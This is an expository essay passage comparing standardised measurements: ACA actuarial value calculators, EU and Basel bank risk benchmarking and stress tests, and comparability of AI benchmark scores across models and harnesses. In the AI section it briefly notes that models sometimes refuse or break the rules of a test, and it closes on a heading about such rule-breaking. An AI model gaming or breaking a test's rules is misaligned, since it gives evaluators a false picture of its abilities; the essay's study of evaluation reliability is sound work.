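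The values become misleading when a plan's members differ from the standard population. Suppose an employer has ten staff, nine with bills of $3,000 and one with bills of $50,000. The low-deductible plan would pay 71 per cent of their costs and the high-deductible plan only 60 per cent. Applying a standard death rate to a fund whose pensioners die young creates the same kind of mismatch.

Even in the standard population, the percentage describes few individuals. For the median adult in the table, the low-deductible plan pays about 25 per cent of the year's costs and the high-deductible plan pays nothing. Plans reach 70 per cent by paying most of the bills of a small minority with very high costs. *About that actuarial value*, a post by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public insurance, highlights a 2017 *Health Affairs* paper whose title states that actuarial values overstate the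 coverage most enrollees get.

A plan with a higher actuarial value can even cost a typical member more. McDevitt and Lore compare a 68 per cent plan that helps pay for office visits and prescriptions before the deductible is met with a 72 per cent plan that has a lower annual limit on out-of-pocket costs. The median adult would pay $786 less a year in the 68 per cent plan, while someone at the 95th percentile would save over $2,300 in the 72 per cent plan.

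### One design, four values

The Act requires the government to value every plan as if it covered a standard population, regardless of who actually joins. The American Academy of Actuaries, the profession's American public policy body, has objected for years that separate tables for each metal level undermine this. Its committee ran the same plan designs through all four sets of tables. American Academy of Actuaries (2024) gives these results for a plan that pays nothing until a member has spent $8,250 and everything after that:

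| Tables used | 2020 calculator | 2024 calculator | 2025 calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 59.1% | 62.4% | 61.5% |
| Silver | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% |
| Gold | 60.0% | 65.9% | 66.1% |
| Platinum | 60.8% | 64.3% | 66.4% |

The plan's terms are the same in every row, but its value changes because people in more generous plans generally have higher bills, so more of their spending lies above $8,250, where the plan pays.

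CMS uses separate tables because of induced demand, meaning that people use more care when they pay less of its price. The same people would use more care in a platinum plan than in a bronze plan, and CMS wants the calculation to reflect that. The Academy accepts an adjustment for induced demand but objects that the tables also reflect differences in health, since they come from the people who actually chose each level (American Academy of Actuaries, 2023). The committee would start from one population for all levels and add only the extra care that more generous cover encourages.

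The 2024 figures support the Academy. The design scored lower on the platinum tables than on the gold ones, and induced demand cannot explain that, because more generous cover should not make people use less care. CMS has explored several ways of building a single table and says it will keep testing others, but it kept separate tables for 2027. McDevitt and Lore go further than the Academy and would make no adjustment for behaviour. They argue that a buyer choosing between silver and gold may mainly want to know what each plan would pay towards the same bills.

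Separate tables distort a comparison of two gold plans only slightly, because both use the same tables and most of the error cancels. They distort comparisons between levels more. In the 2025 calculator, the $8,250 design has a value of 61.5 per cent on the bronze tables, and a design with a $1,500 deductible has a value of 82.0 per cent on the gold tables, a gap of 20.5 points. The gap would be 17.5 points if both designs used the bronze tables and 15.9 if both used the gold tables. The order is right, but the separate tables exaggerate the difference in generosity by 3 to 5 points.

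Changes to the calculator and its data can also disturb comparisons over time. CMS changed the weights for platinum enrollees in the 2027 calculator, along with the underlying data. *Impact of the 2027 Federal Actuarial Value Calculator Updates* (Johnson and Anderson, 2026) reports that average spending in the platinum tables rose by 62 per cent in one year, to $14,965, while the average in the bronze tables was $5,413. The actuarial value of the government's standard platinum plan for 2026 rose from 88.03 to 92.08 per cent with no change in the plan's terms, exceeding the permitted maximum of 92. The standard gold plan rose by only 1 point. Some increase is normal, because rising prices push more spending above a fixed deductible, but most of the platinum plan's increase seems to come from the new tables.

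### Plans the software cannot handle

Some plans have features that the calculator has no input for. The federal rule, which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces, gives their insurers two options. The insurer can fit the plan to the closest terms the calculator accepts and have an actuary certify that the fit is appropriate. Or it can enter the terms that fit and have an actuary calculate and certify an adjustment for the rest.

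Both options bring back some of the judgement that the calculator was meant to remove. McDevitt and Lore give the example of a plan that lowers the deductible for members who join a wellness programme. An actuary has to estimate how many will join, and two actuaries may reasonably disagree. McDevitt and Lore recommend a signed report listing the assumptions, so that others can repeat the calculation.

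A plan can need an adjustment even when its features are ordinary. The American Academy of Actuaries (2022) pointed out that the calculator counted copays towards the deductible, although many insurers did not. Those insurers needed an adjustment until CMS changed the formula for 2024.

Insurers also make some choices within the calculator. If a plan has two tiers of doctors and hospitals, the insurer enters its own estimate of how much care members will get from each tier. CMS warns that, for a plan with no deductible, whether the insurer ticks the "subject to deductible" box for certain services can change the result, even though the plan is the same. The CMS user guide explains how to enter such plans.

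### Where the national population does not fit

For a plan with standard features, two insurers that correctly enter the same terms into the calculator get the same percentage to two decimal places. With it, KFF's three firms would have arrived at one deductible instead of three. The calculator therefore removes most differences in how insurers apply the method, but every insurer still has to use data on a national population that may not resemble its own market.

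Price differences are one reason the standard calculation can misstate a plan's coverage. Suppose an insurer pays 20 per cent less than average for every service and sells the high-deductible plan from the example. Its members' bills exceed $3,500 less often, so the plan covers about 66 per cent of their costs, but the standard calculation still gives 70. Its members also pay less, about $1,520 a year on average instead of $1,657, and the percentage does not show that either. The rule lets a state submit its own population data for federal approval, which could make the calculation more accurate within that state but would make its plans harder to compare with plans elsewhere.

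CMS describes the calculator as a tool for comparing plans, not for pricing them, and insurers use their own estimates when they set premiums. For one bronze plan with a $12,000 deductible, Johnson and Anderson give a federal value of 59.5 per cent and a pricing value of 57.7 per cent. The American Academy of Actuaries attributes many such gaps to differences in what insurers pay for care and in how doctors practise.

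The percentage also omits things that matter to buyers. Apart from emergency care, it counts only treatment by doctors and hospitals that have a contract with the insurer, known as the plan's network. A plan with a few local doctors gets the same value as a plan with hundreds if members pay the same charges. Members who go outside the network may pay much more than the value suggests. The calculation also leaves out the quality of care and, as CBPP's *What Level of Coverage Will Health Reform Likely Provide?* notes, the cost of services the plan does not cover.

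When every insurer uses the same calculator, it can be harder to notice that the data fit some of them badly. KFF's readers could see from the three deductibles that the estimates were uncertain. With a shared calculator, identical plans get identical values, and those values don't show which insurers the national population fits badly.

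## How much do banks' results differ when they apply the same rules to the same portfolio?

Banking rules leave more decisions to banks than the American plan calculator leaves to insurers. Supervisors measure the effect of those decisions with a hypothetical portfolio exercise. They invent a set of holdings, such as a particular government bond or an option on a particular share, and ask many banks to calculate the capital the rules would require for it.

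Every bank has the same portfolio, so true risk and misfit are the same for all of them and cancel when one bank's result is subtracted from another's:

reported gap = application difference of bank A − application difference of bank B

Giving banks the same portfolio removes differences in risk less completely when the portfolio is made up of loans. A bank that is good at pursuing late payers will lose less on a given borrower than a bank that is bad at it, so a loan's risk depends partly on which bank made it. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), a study of credit risk, therefore claims only that identical exposures "should largely eliminate" differences in risk.

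### Measuring the spread

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts much of the detail of European banking rules, runs these exercises every year. It summarises the results for each portfolio as interquartile dispersion. Q1 is the figure that a quarter of the banks fall below, and Q3 is the figure that a quarter of them exceed:

interquartile dispersion = |(Q3 − Q1) ÷ (Q3 + Q1)|

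If Q1 is 92 and Q3 is 108, the dispersion is 16 ÷ 200, or 8 per cent. The middle half of the banks then lie within 8 per cent of 100, but the bank at Q3 reports 17 per cent more than the bank at Q1.

The measure does not depend on how far out the remaining banks are. If the highest bank in this example reported 1,000 instead of 110, the dispersion would still be 8 per cent. This makes the measure robust to a stray typing error, but it also hides a bank that has seriously misapplied the rules.

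### The standardised market-risk method

Market risk is the risk of losing money when prices, interest rates or exchange rates move. Banks can calculate the capital they need for it by a standardised method, and the main part of that method has three steps:

1. The bank works out how much the value of each holding would change if one market price or rate moved slightly. The result is called a sensitivity.
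2. It assigns each sensitivity to a category, or bucket, for example by industry or credit quality. Each bucket has a prescribed risk weight.
3. It multiplies each sensitivity by its weight and combines the results with prescribed correlations, which determine how far a gain on one holding may offset a loss on another. It does this with high, medium and low correlations and keeps the highest total.

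Options need further calculations because their value does not change in proportion to prices and also depends on how volatile those prices are. The method then adds a charge for the risk that an issuer defaults and another for exotic instruments.

The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks in 13 countries. More than 30 of them typically reported results for interest rate and currency portfolios, but at most 16 did for commodity portfolios. The results below are for the main part of the method.

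| Average interquartile dispersion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | 17% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Interest rates | 11% | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Currencies | 2% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Commodities | 26% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Credit spreads | 22% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| All five classes | 16% | 13% | 11% | 8% |

Credit spreads are the extra yield investors demand for lending to a riskier borrower. The EBA attributes the fall from 16 to 8 per cent to better data and better application of the method.

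The bottom row matches the simple average of the five classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Commodities have only eight portfolios, yet they account for almost all of the improvement between 2024 and 2025. Dispersion on one of the eight, a pair of gold contracts, fell from 57 to 7 per cent. Banks' results for equities and interest rates became slightly less consistent over the same period.

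A few portfolios account for most of the average dispersion in both the equity and interest-rate classes. Three of the 31 equity portfolios account for two thirds of the average, and the other 28 have an average dispersion of about 5 per cent. On one of the three, 14 banks reported charges ranging from 308,000 to 220 million. On another, the dispersion is 99 per cent, but the median charge is only 40, so the disagreement hardly matters. Six of the 36 interest-rate portfolios account for four fifths of the average, and the other 30 average about 2 per cent. Banks therefore come close to agreeing on most portfolios. Where they do not, their results often form clusters, which suggests that groups of banks have read the rules differently.

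### Why the results differ

The largest cause is an instruction about exchange rates. A bank that keeps its accounts in euros and holds a dollar bond can lose money if the dollar falls. The EBA told banks to leave this risk out unless it was intrinsic to the instrument, so that a bond portfolio would test only how they handled bonds. Some banks still included it. The agency suspects that some banks' systems calculate the exchange-rate sensitivity automatically when staff enter a trade, which makes it hard to separate out afterwards.

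Eighteen banks reported results for a credit portfolio of dollar instruments. The median charge was 67,355, but the third quartile was 157,565, so at least a quarter of the banks reported more than twice the median. With a first quartile of 61,785, the dispersion was 44 per cent. Yet the banks' sensitivities to credit spreads, the main risk in the portfolio, had a dispersion of only 3 per cent. For a British government bond, the dispersion was 41 per cent overall but 1 per cent for the interest-rate sensitivity.

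The instruction made results harder to compare, although the EBA had written it to make comparison easier and banks, when consulted, had asked to keep it for that reason. The EBA attributes this part of the dispersion to the exercise itself, because it expects banks to account correctly for exchange-rate risk on their actual holdings.

Other causes of variation, such as the choice of bucket, would affect real capital requirements. The German company Bayer makes both medicines and agricultural chemicals. For an option on its shares, 29 banks used the consumer-goods bucket and two used basic materials, which has a risk weight a third higher. The year before, five had used basic materials. Banks that choose different buckets can report different charges even if they all calculate the sensitivity correctly.

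Banks also have to classify maturity, and mistakes there can have a larger effect. The gold portfolio consists of a contract to buy 3,500 ounces in six months and another to sell the same amount in twelve. Prices for the two dates can move differently, so the contracts do not cancel exactly. But some banks assigned nearly all of both sensitivities to the same date, which made the two offset each other completely. The lowest charge was 61,132, compared with a median of 403,418. The portfolio's dispersion, at 7 per cent, does not reflect this gap.

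Banks also disagreed about who had issued a bond. One portfolio combines a bond from a financing subsidiary of Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms group, with a credit default swap that pays out if Telefónica itself defaults. Some banks entered the parent company as the issuer of both. The rules allow more offsetting when the issuer is the same, which makes the capital charge much lower. The EBA considers this an error, since the issuer should be the legal entity that issued the bond. It warns supervisors that changing the name attached to one instrument can substantially alter a bank's capital requirement.

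Two banks can follow the rules correctly and still get different results, as two lenders could under the national options in the older Basel rules. For example, a bank with an option on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large companies in the euro area, may treat the index as a single item or break it down into its member companies. Banks that broke it down generally got more varied sensitivities.

Finally, some banks left out parts of the calculation. For one complex equity option, 20 banks reported the main charge, 19 the charge for exotic instruments and 18 the default charge. The default charge had an average dispersion of 9 per cent among the banks that reported it. In one portfolio of government bonds, some banks did not give Italian debt the zero weight the rules prescribe. This made their charge too high, but the same mistake could make the charge too low on a portfolio with bets against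 Italian bonds. A supervisor therefore cannot correct for such errors by adding or subtracting a fixed percentage.

### When the bank only has to run the formula

The EBA also set 387 validation portfolios, for which it supplied the sensitivities and buckets, so banks only had to combine them using the prescribed formula. Dispersion should therefore have been zero, and on most of these portfolios it was.

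Only ten banks submitted results, about a quarter of those that should have, and they may be the ones with the best systems. Some of their results were still wrong. On one interest-rate portfolio, the interquartile dispersion was zero even though the median was 1,049 and the highest result was 4,925. The EBA draws no conclusion about how consistently banks across the EU apply the formula.

The validation results help show where the differences arise. The participating banks disagreed little when combining the numbers, but in the full exercise they disagreed a good deal over which risks to include and how to classify them. A regulator that wants more consistent results will therefore gain more from clearer definitions and worked examples than from a simpler formula.

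The average of 8 per cent may overstate or understate how much results would differ for banks' actual trading books. The exchange-rate instruction may have inflated it. But it may be too low because the invented portfolios contain mostly ordinary instruments, and because the participating banks have permission to use internal models and are likely to have more expertise than the rest. The EBA plans to include other banks that use the standardised method, and their results may well be less consistent.

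### Internal models and real loan books

In its market-risk exercise, the EBA found that banks' results for many portfolios varied more when they used their own models to estimate value at risk than when they calculated the standardised charge. Value at risk is an estimate of how much a bank might lose in bad market conditions.

Most of the capital that banks hold is for credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. A bank with permission to use internal models estimates each borrower's probability of default over the next year. Under the advanced version of this approach, it also estimates loss given default, the share of the loan it will lose if the borrower defaults. A regulatory formula converts these estimates into a risk weight that is proportional to the loss given default. A bank that estimates a loss of 40 per cent therefore needs twice as much capital for the same borrower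 as one that estimates 20 per cent.

The Basel Committee published two studies in 2013 on how much banks' risk estimates differ. Its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013) covered market risk in January, and a second study covered credit risk in July. The credit-risk study used two methods to separate differences in what banks hold from differences in how they measure its risk.

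The Basel Committee first compared the real balance sheets of more than 100 large banks. Average risk weights varied widely, and differences in the mix of assets explained up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights for credit risk. This part of the variation is intended, because a bank that lends mostly to governments should have a lower average weight than one that lends mostly to small firms. The rest came from the practices of banks and their supervisors. The Committee could not determine the exact split, because two loan books that look alike in the data may carry different risks.

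For 67 of the banks, the data also allowed a comparison with the simple risk weights of 1988. Average weights ranged from 22 to 64 per cent under the old rules and from 11 to 62 per cent under the newer ones. The standard deviation rose from 24 to 34 per cent of the mean. Finer measurement should increase the spread if banks' risks really differ, so a wider spread does not by itself show that the results are less comparable.

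The second method was a hypothetical portfolio exercise, in which 32 banks from 13 countries and territories assessed the same governments, banks and large companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were, in both the probability of default and the loss given default. For example, if one bank assigns three companies default probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 per cent, and another assigns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, their rankings are identical. But the first bank will report less risk and need less capital, so the two banks' capital ratios are not comparable.

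To show how these differences could affect a whole bank, the Basel Committee started from a capital ratio of 10 per cent and replaced each bank's risk weights with the median ones. The ratio moved by less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, and by up to two points in either direction at the extremes. For example, a bank with capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100 would fall to a ratio of 8 per cent if the median weights raised those assets to 125. The Committee assumed that each bank treats the rest of its lending to governments, banks and companies as it treated the borrowers in the exercise.

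Banks disagreed least about companies and most about governments. Large companies, banks and especially governments rarely default, so a bank has few past losses to base its estimates on. Two careful statisticians could reach quite different answers from so little data. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect real uncertainty about the risk, which a common method would hide but not reduce.

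### Have internal models become more consistent?

The EU has been trying to make these models more alike since 2016, through measures that include common definitions of default and guidelines for estimating the main quantities. Many banks had still not finished adapting their models in September 2025.

The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) measures progress using banks' real loan books, so its figures combine differences in risk with differences in practice. Estimated default probabilities have converged for companies, for other banks and for loans secured on property. For companies, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles fell from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025, while the gap between the quartiles hardly changed. The outlying banks moved towards the others, which the gap between the quartiles alone would not have shown. Estimates of loss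 given default show no clear trend.

The EBA tested whether the remaining differences reflect risk by sorting banks into four groups according to their borrowers' default rate over the previous ten years. If the models worked alike, banks with higher default rates should report clearly higher default probabilities. On average they do, but the groups' estimates overlap heavily, and among lenders to companies, the estimates of the two groups with the lowest default rates barely differ. The agency concludes that the risk in the loan books does not seem to justify all of the spread. It lists differences in length of data history, safety margins and calibration methods as possible causes to investigate.

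It made a similar check on loss given default. A bank with more collateral should lose less when a borrower defaults, but the average ratio of loans to collateral explained only 15 per cent of the variance in estimates among lenders to companies. Even among the better-secured banks, estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. Some of this variation may reflect real differences, because courts in some countries are slower to let a lender recover its money, and collateral is only a rough indicator of what the lender will recover. A hypothetical portfolio would remove those differences, but it would test the models on invented loans instead of the ones banks actually hold.

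Banks' results differ much less when the regulator prescribes some of the values. In the simpler version of the internal approach, the bank estimates the probability of default but the regulator sets the loss given default. For loans to companies, the EBA reports that the standard deviation of the loss figures banks used was 14 per cent of the average under this version, and 32 per cent where banks made their own estimates. When the banks using prescribed values made their own loss estimates for their published accounts, the figure was 52 per cent. Accounting estimates follow the economy more closely, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prescribed values, but they clearly suppress much of the variation.

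The same caution applies to minimum values. In the data for December 2024, banks could not use an average loss given default below 10 per cent for mortgages to households. Many would otherwise have done so, as their accounting estimates show. The standard deviation of loss given default was 38 per cent of the average under the capital rules and 112 per cent in the accounts. Where several banks report the minimum, their figures agree because the rule prevents lower ones, so the agreement is not evidence that their mortgages are equally safe.

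### The output floor

The Basel Committee applied the idea of a minimum to the whole bank in its reforms of December 2017. Under the output floor, a bank that uses internal models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets by the standardised methods. The total it uses for its capital requirement cannot be lower than 72.5 per cent of the standardised one:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (internal-model total) and (0.725 × standardised total)

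The EU is phasing the floor in, starting at 50 per cent in 2025 and reaching 72.5 per cent in 2030.

Suppose banks A and B each have standardised risk-weighted assets of 100. A's models give 50 and B's give 70. Without the floor, A needs 29 per cent less capital than B. With it, both must use 72.5. If the two banks have the same risk and A's models are more lenient, the floor has removed a difference in how they apply the rules. If A's loans are safer, the floor has hidden a true difference in risk. The reported figures are the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from them which has happened.

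The floor also weakens the incentive to hold safer loans. Bank A can replace safe loans with riskier ones of the same standardised weight, and its requirement will not rise until its internal total has increased by 45 per cent, from 50 to 72.5. If it switches to safer loans of the same standardised weight, its requirement will not fall. The floor also does not reduce differences above it. If the models had given 75 and 95, both banks would have used their own figures.

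The better the banks' models were, the more serious the loss of risk sensitivity. The Basel Committee uses "risk sensitivity" to mean either how finely rules distinguish between exposures or how correctly they distinguish sound banks from those likely to fail. The output floor reduces sensitivity in the first sense, but it does so in the second only if the distinctions it removes were accurate. The hypothetical portfolio exercises give reason to doubt that all of them were.

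Banks and supervisors now have another reason to care about consistency in the standardised methods, because for a bank at the floor, an error in the standardised total causes a proportional error in the capital requirement. If bank A's standardised total were 8 per cent too high, its requirement would also be 8 per cent too high.

### Does self-interest move the figures?

A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, so it can lend more or pay more to its shareholders. Banks' estimates may differ partly because of this incentive, or only because the task is hard and the instructions are unclear.

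For the 2025 credit-risk exercise, supervisors assessed whether each bank had a good reason for departing from the benchmark. According to the EBA, around 10 to 13 per cent of estimates in several types of lending were too low without justification, while the share that were too high without justification rarely exceeded 5 per cent. One would expect innocent errors to be split about evenly between low and high. But supervisors probably look harder for low estimates, because European law requires them to act when a bank underestimates its capital needs. In the market-risk exercise, supervisors reported on 39 banks and found two unjustified underestimates and two unjustified overestimates.

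The errors in the market-risk exercise do not consistently favour the banks either. Treating Telefónica and its financing company as a single issuer lowers the charge, as does offsetting the gold contracts completely. But mistakenly including exchange-rate risk more than doubled the charge for some banks, and denying Italian bonds their zero weight also raised it. These errors look more like misunderstandings than strategy. However, a bank gains little by understating the risk of an invented portfolio, because it holds no capital against it and its supervisor is watching, so the exercise detects opportunism poorly even though it is good at finding inconsistent practice.

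Another approach is to compare banks' estimates with actual defaults. In every type of lending, the default probabilities that banks reported for December 2024 were on average higher than the yearly default rates of the preceding ten years. This suggests that banks do not generally understate the probability of default. The evidence is limited, however, because those ten years do not include the 2008 crisis, and capital requirements exist mainly for years like 2008. The EBA also notes that defaults on most types of loans to households and small firms have been rising since 2022, and that banks' estimates have in some cases risen more slowly.

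None of this isolates the banks' motives. A more direct test is possible because large companies borrow from several banks at once. A researcher with access to supervisory records can compare those banks' estimates for one company on one date, much as Lauletta compared pension plans before and after a change of actuary. If the banks with the least capital to spare regularly gave the lowest risk estimates for the same borrower, unclear instructions would be a poor explanation, because there is no obvious reason they would confuse these banks more than others. But a bank that underestimates risk for honest reasons also tends to hold little capital, so the researcher would need to see estimates fall after something else had put a bank's capital under pressure.

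### Who should run a stress test?

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. The EU and the United States both give large banks a common scenario that includes paths for output, unemployment and house prices, but differ in who does the calculation.

In the EU test, each bank projects its losses and income with its own models, following the European Banking Authority's common method. The method limits the banks' choices in several ways, such as by requiring them to assume that the size and mix of their business stay the same throughout. Supervisors then question projections that look too favourable, and banks may have to revise them. In the US test, the Federal Reserve collects detailed data from the banks and projects the losses with its own models.

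The US design removes most differences in how banks apply the rules. Two banks that submit the same data on the same loans get the same projected loss, and neither can improve its result by choosing a more optimistic model. But a common model can fit a bank poorly. A bank may know that its borrowers are more reliable than they appear in the data, yet its losses are projected as if they were average. A bank in the EU test can build that knowledge into its own model. Its supervisor then has to decide whether the lower projected loss reflects better borrowers or excessive optimism, while knowing far less about the borrowers than the bank does.

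The recession in the scenario normally does not happen, so nobody finds out whether a bank's projected loss was right. A European supervisor can compare a bank's projection with those of similar banks, but cannot tell from this whether all of them are too optimistic.

If a single official model underestimates losses on some kind of loan, every bank that makes such loans will look safer than it is. Banks that learn how the model works can also shift towards the loans whose losses it underestimates. An indicator may lose its predictive power once regulators rely on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law, which the Basel Committee lists among the obstacles to measuring risk. The Committee also sees some value in diverse approaches to managing risk, because banks that see risk in the same way may act in the same way, which can make the financial system less stable.

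A supervisor can use both designs by letting banks make their own projections and running a common model alongside them. A large gap between the two results would show which banks to question first, as with the local and standard figures of the British pension funds.

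## Does the same test measure the same thing in different AI models?

When bank supervisors give many banks the same invented portfolio, the banks' calculations vary. In an AI evaluation, testers give different models the same tasks to learn about the models themselves. If the test suits one model badly, subtracting one model's score from another's does not remove the resulting error. The earlier formula still applies, with ability in place of true risk.

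### From task set to reported score

A protocol can fix both the tasks in a test and the rule for combining the results, but any mix of tasks favours some models over others. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of MMLU, a widely used benchmark (a published test with fixed tasks) with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose model A answers 80 per cent of the law questions and 60 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly, while model B answers 74 and 90 per cent. Across the law and chemistry questions together, A scores 77.1 per cent and B 76.3. If the two subjects counted equally, A would score 70 per cent and B 82.

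Tasks with many steps need a harness. A protocol can specify the harness's tools, memory and instructions, along with settings such as how random the model's answers are. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists several such settings that can change a single model's results, and warns that tests designed for chat models may not work for models that use tools.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, for example by trying different prompts. A protocol can fix the prompt or the hours spent, but one prompt may suit some models better than others, and a developer knows its own model better than an outsider does. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports trying several methods and still calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do. Lower bounds alone don't show which of two models is more capable. If model A can solve at least 60 per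 cent of the tasks and model B at least 50 per cent, B may still be able to solve more.

The computing budget can be a limit on money, time, attempts or tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Giving two models the same limit on one of these rarely gives them equal limits on the others. The number of attempts also affects the gap between their scores. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, a model gets five attempts at each task and full credit if any of them succeeds completely. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 30 per cent of attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 83 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds on 60 per cent will do so 99 per cent of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to 16.

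An exact scoring rule may still not cover cases where a model refuses to answer or breaks the rules of the test, and models differ in how often they do either. Someone also has to choose which result to report. When OpenAI asked two versions of Astra to predict how mutations change a protein called SHP2, the released version scored 0.40 and a version without refusal training scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher score. A developer that tries more versions or settings will tend to report a higher best score, because scores vary between runs partly by luck.

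### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have long had to ask whether one test works equally well for different groups of people. Sühr and colleagues apply a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. A score X is measurement invariant if, for every level of ability y and every group g,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here ξ is the ability, F is the distribution of scores given the conditions to the right of the bar, and g, for AI, is the model or kind of model. The equation means that once the ability is known, learning which system took the test gives no further information about its likely score.

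For a single item that a model either solves or fails, the distribution reduces to a probability of success. Suppose the item is a puzzle game in which a rule revealed on move 5 becomes important on move 200. Two models are equally good at working out rules. Model A writes the rule down in visible notes, while model B keeps it in private reasoning, which the harness deletes after every move. A solves the puzzle 70 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. The item is not invariant, because the two models differ in their chance of success despite being equally good at working out rules, and B's score understates that ability.

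That verdict depends on what the item is supposed to measure. If it is meant to measure the ability to solve puzzles with only one's own notes as memory, B has less of that ability and the item is fair. Testers must therefore decide what they want to measure before they can check for invariance. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the evidence for this includes whether the tasks cover the whole ability, whether scores correlate with an outside criterion, and whether they correlate with related tests but not with unrelated ones. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, calls for better practice in establishing validity and offers a checklist.

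A common statistical check for invariance starts from a simple model of each item:

score on item i = α + λ × ability + noise

The intercept α is the expected score at zero on the ability scale, and the loading λ is how much the expected score rises per unit of ability. Researchers estimate both separately for each group and look for significant differences. If the loadings match but the intercepts don't, one group's scores may all be a few points too low. Researchers can still compare scores within that group, but not with other groups' scores.

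*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports such a check between language models that answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as simulated people. When the models received only each person's demographic details, 16 to 22 of the items had significantly different loadings in each of the six model pairs. This is a high failure rate, but a personality questionnaire has no right answers, so the result does not carry over directly to tests of ability.

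Ability tests are harder to check. To find items that treat two groups unequally, researchers usually compare members of the groups who have the same ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, did not use this method because the language of a test affects how well models do, which leaves no clear way to match them. Comparing different models is similarly difficult because finding two equally able models requires a measure of ability that is already known to be fair. A single model also has only one level of ability, so estimating λ requires many models of the same kind. For most published comparisons between leading models, nobody has shown that invariance holds.

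### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the developer, which for Astra preserve private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations (compaction).

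| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousand dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

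The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At any one setting, the Provider Adapter adds 36 to 81 points. The table also shows that the same effort setting does not give the same budget. On the Standard harness, the maximum setting was the cheapest, and the low setting scored half as much as no reasoning.

OpenAI had objected to the benchmark's original harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so deleting it probably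 hurts them more than it would hurt a model that relies on visible notes. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its scores, but ARC Prize's results confirm that the settings matter a great deal.

Much of the press coverage of Astra compared its score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. The technology news site TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 on that harness, which reduces the gap between the two models from 92 points to 55.

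ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent comparison across developers and argues that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its products, because they best match real use. Both positions are reasonable. Testing every model with the same minimal harness shows how the models compare under that setup, but a model that scores low might still be able to do the task with a better harness. A score from a model's own harness is better evidence of what that model can do. If every model uses its own, however, a gap between two scores may come from the models or from how well their harnesses were engineered.

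Pension funds report on both a local and a standard basis for similar reasons, and ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score. A buyer choosing between finished products should compare models in the harnesses they come with, while a researcher studying the models themselves needs to know whether they rank in the same order when the harness changes.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how often it does, using about 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks of models acting as agents. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1. When the things ranked were fixed combinations of model and harness, it was between 0.935 and 0.994. When they were the models alone, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. For a single benchmark, the formula is

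reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because particular tasks suit particular models, H is the corresponding variance for harnesses, and R is the remaining variance. The test uses t tasks and h harnesses. The formula omits any benefit that a harness gives equally to every model, because that benefit does not change the models' order.

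Adding tasks shrinks T/t and R/(t × h) but does not change H/h. If H is as large as M and the testers use two harnesses, reliability cannot rise above 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, however many tasks they add. In the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues studied, an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough, since the nine from the larger of their two sources used only two or three harnesses each. But they suggest that a leaderboard can rank products well even when it ranks the underlying models poorly.

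### When a model breaks the rules of the test

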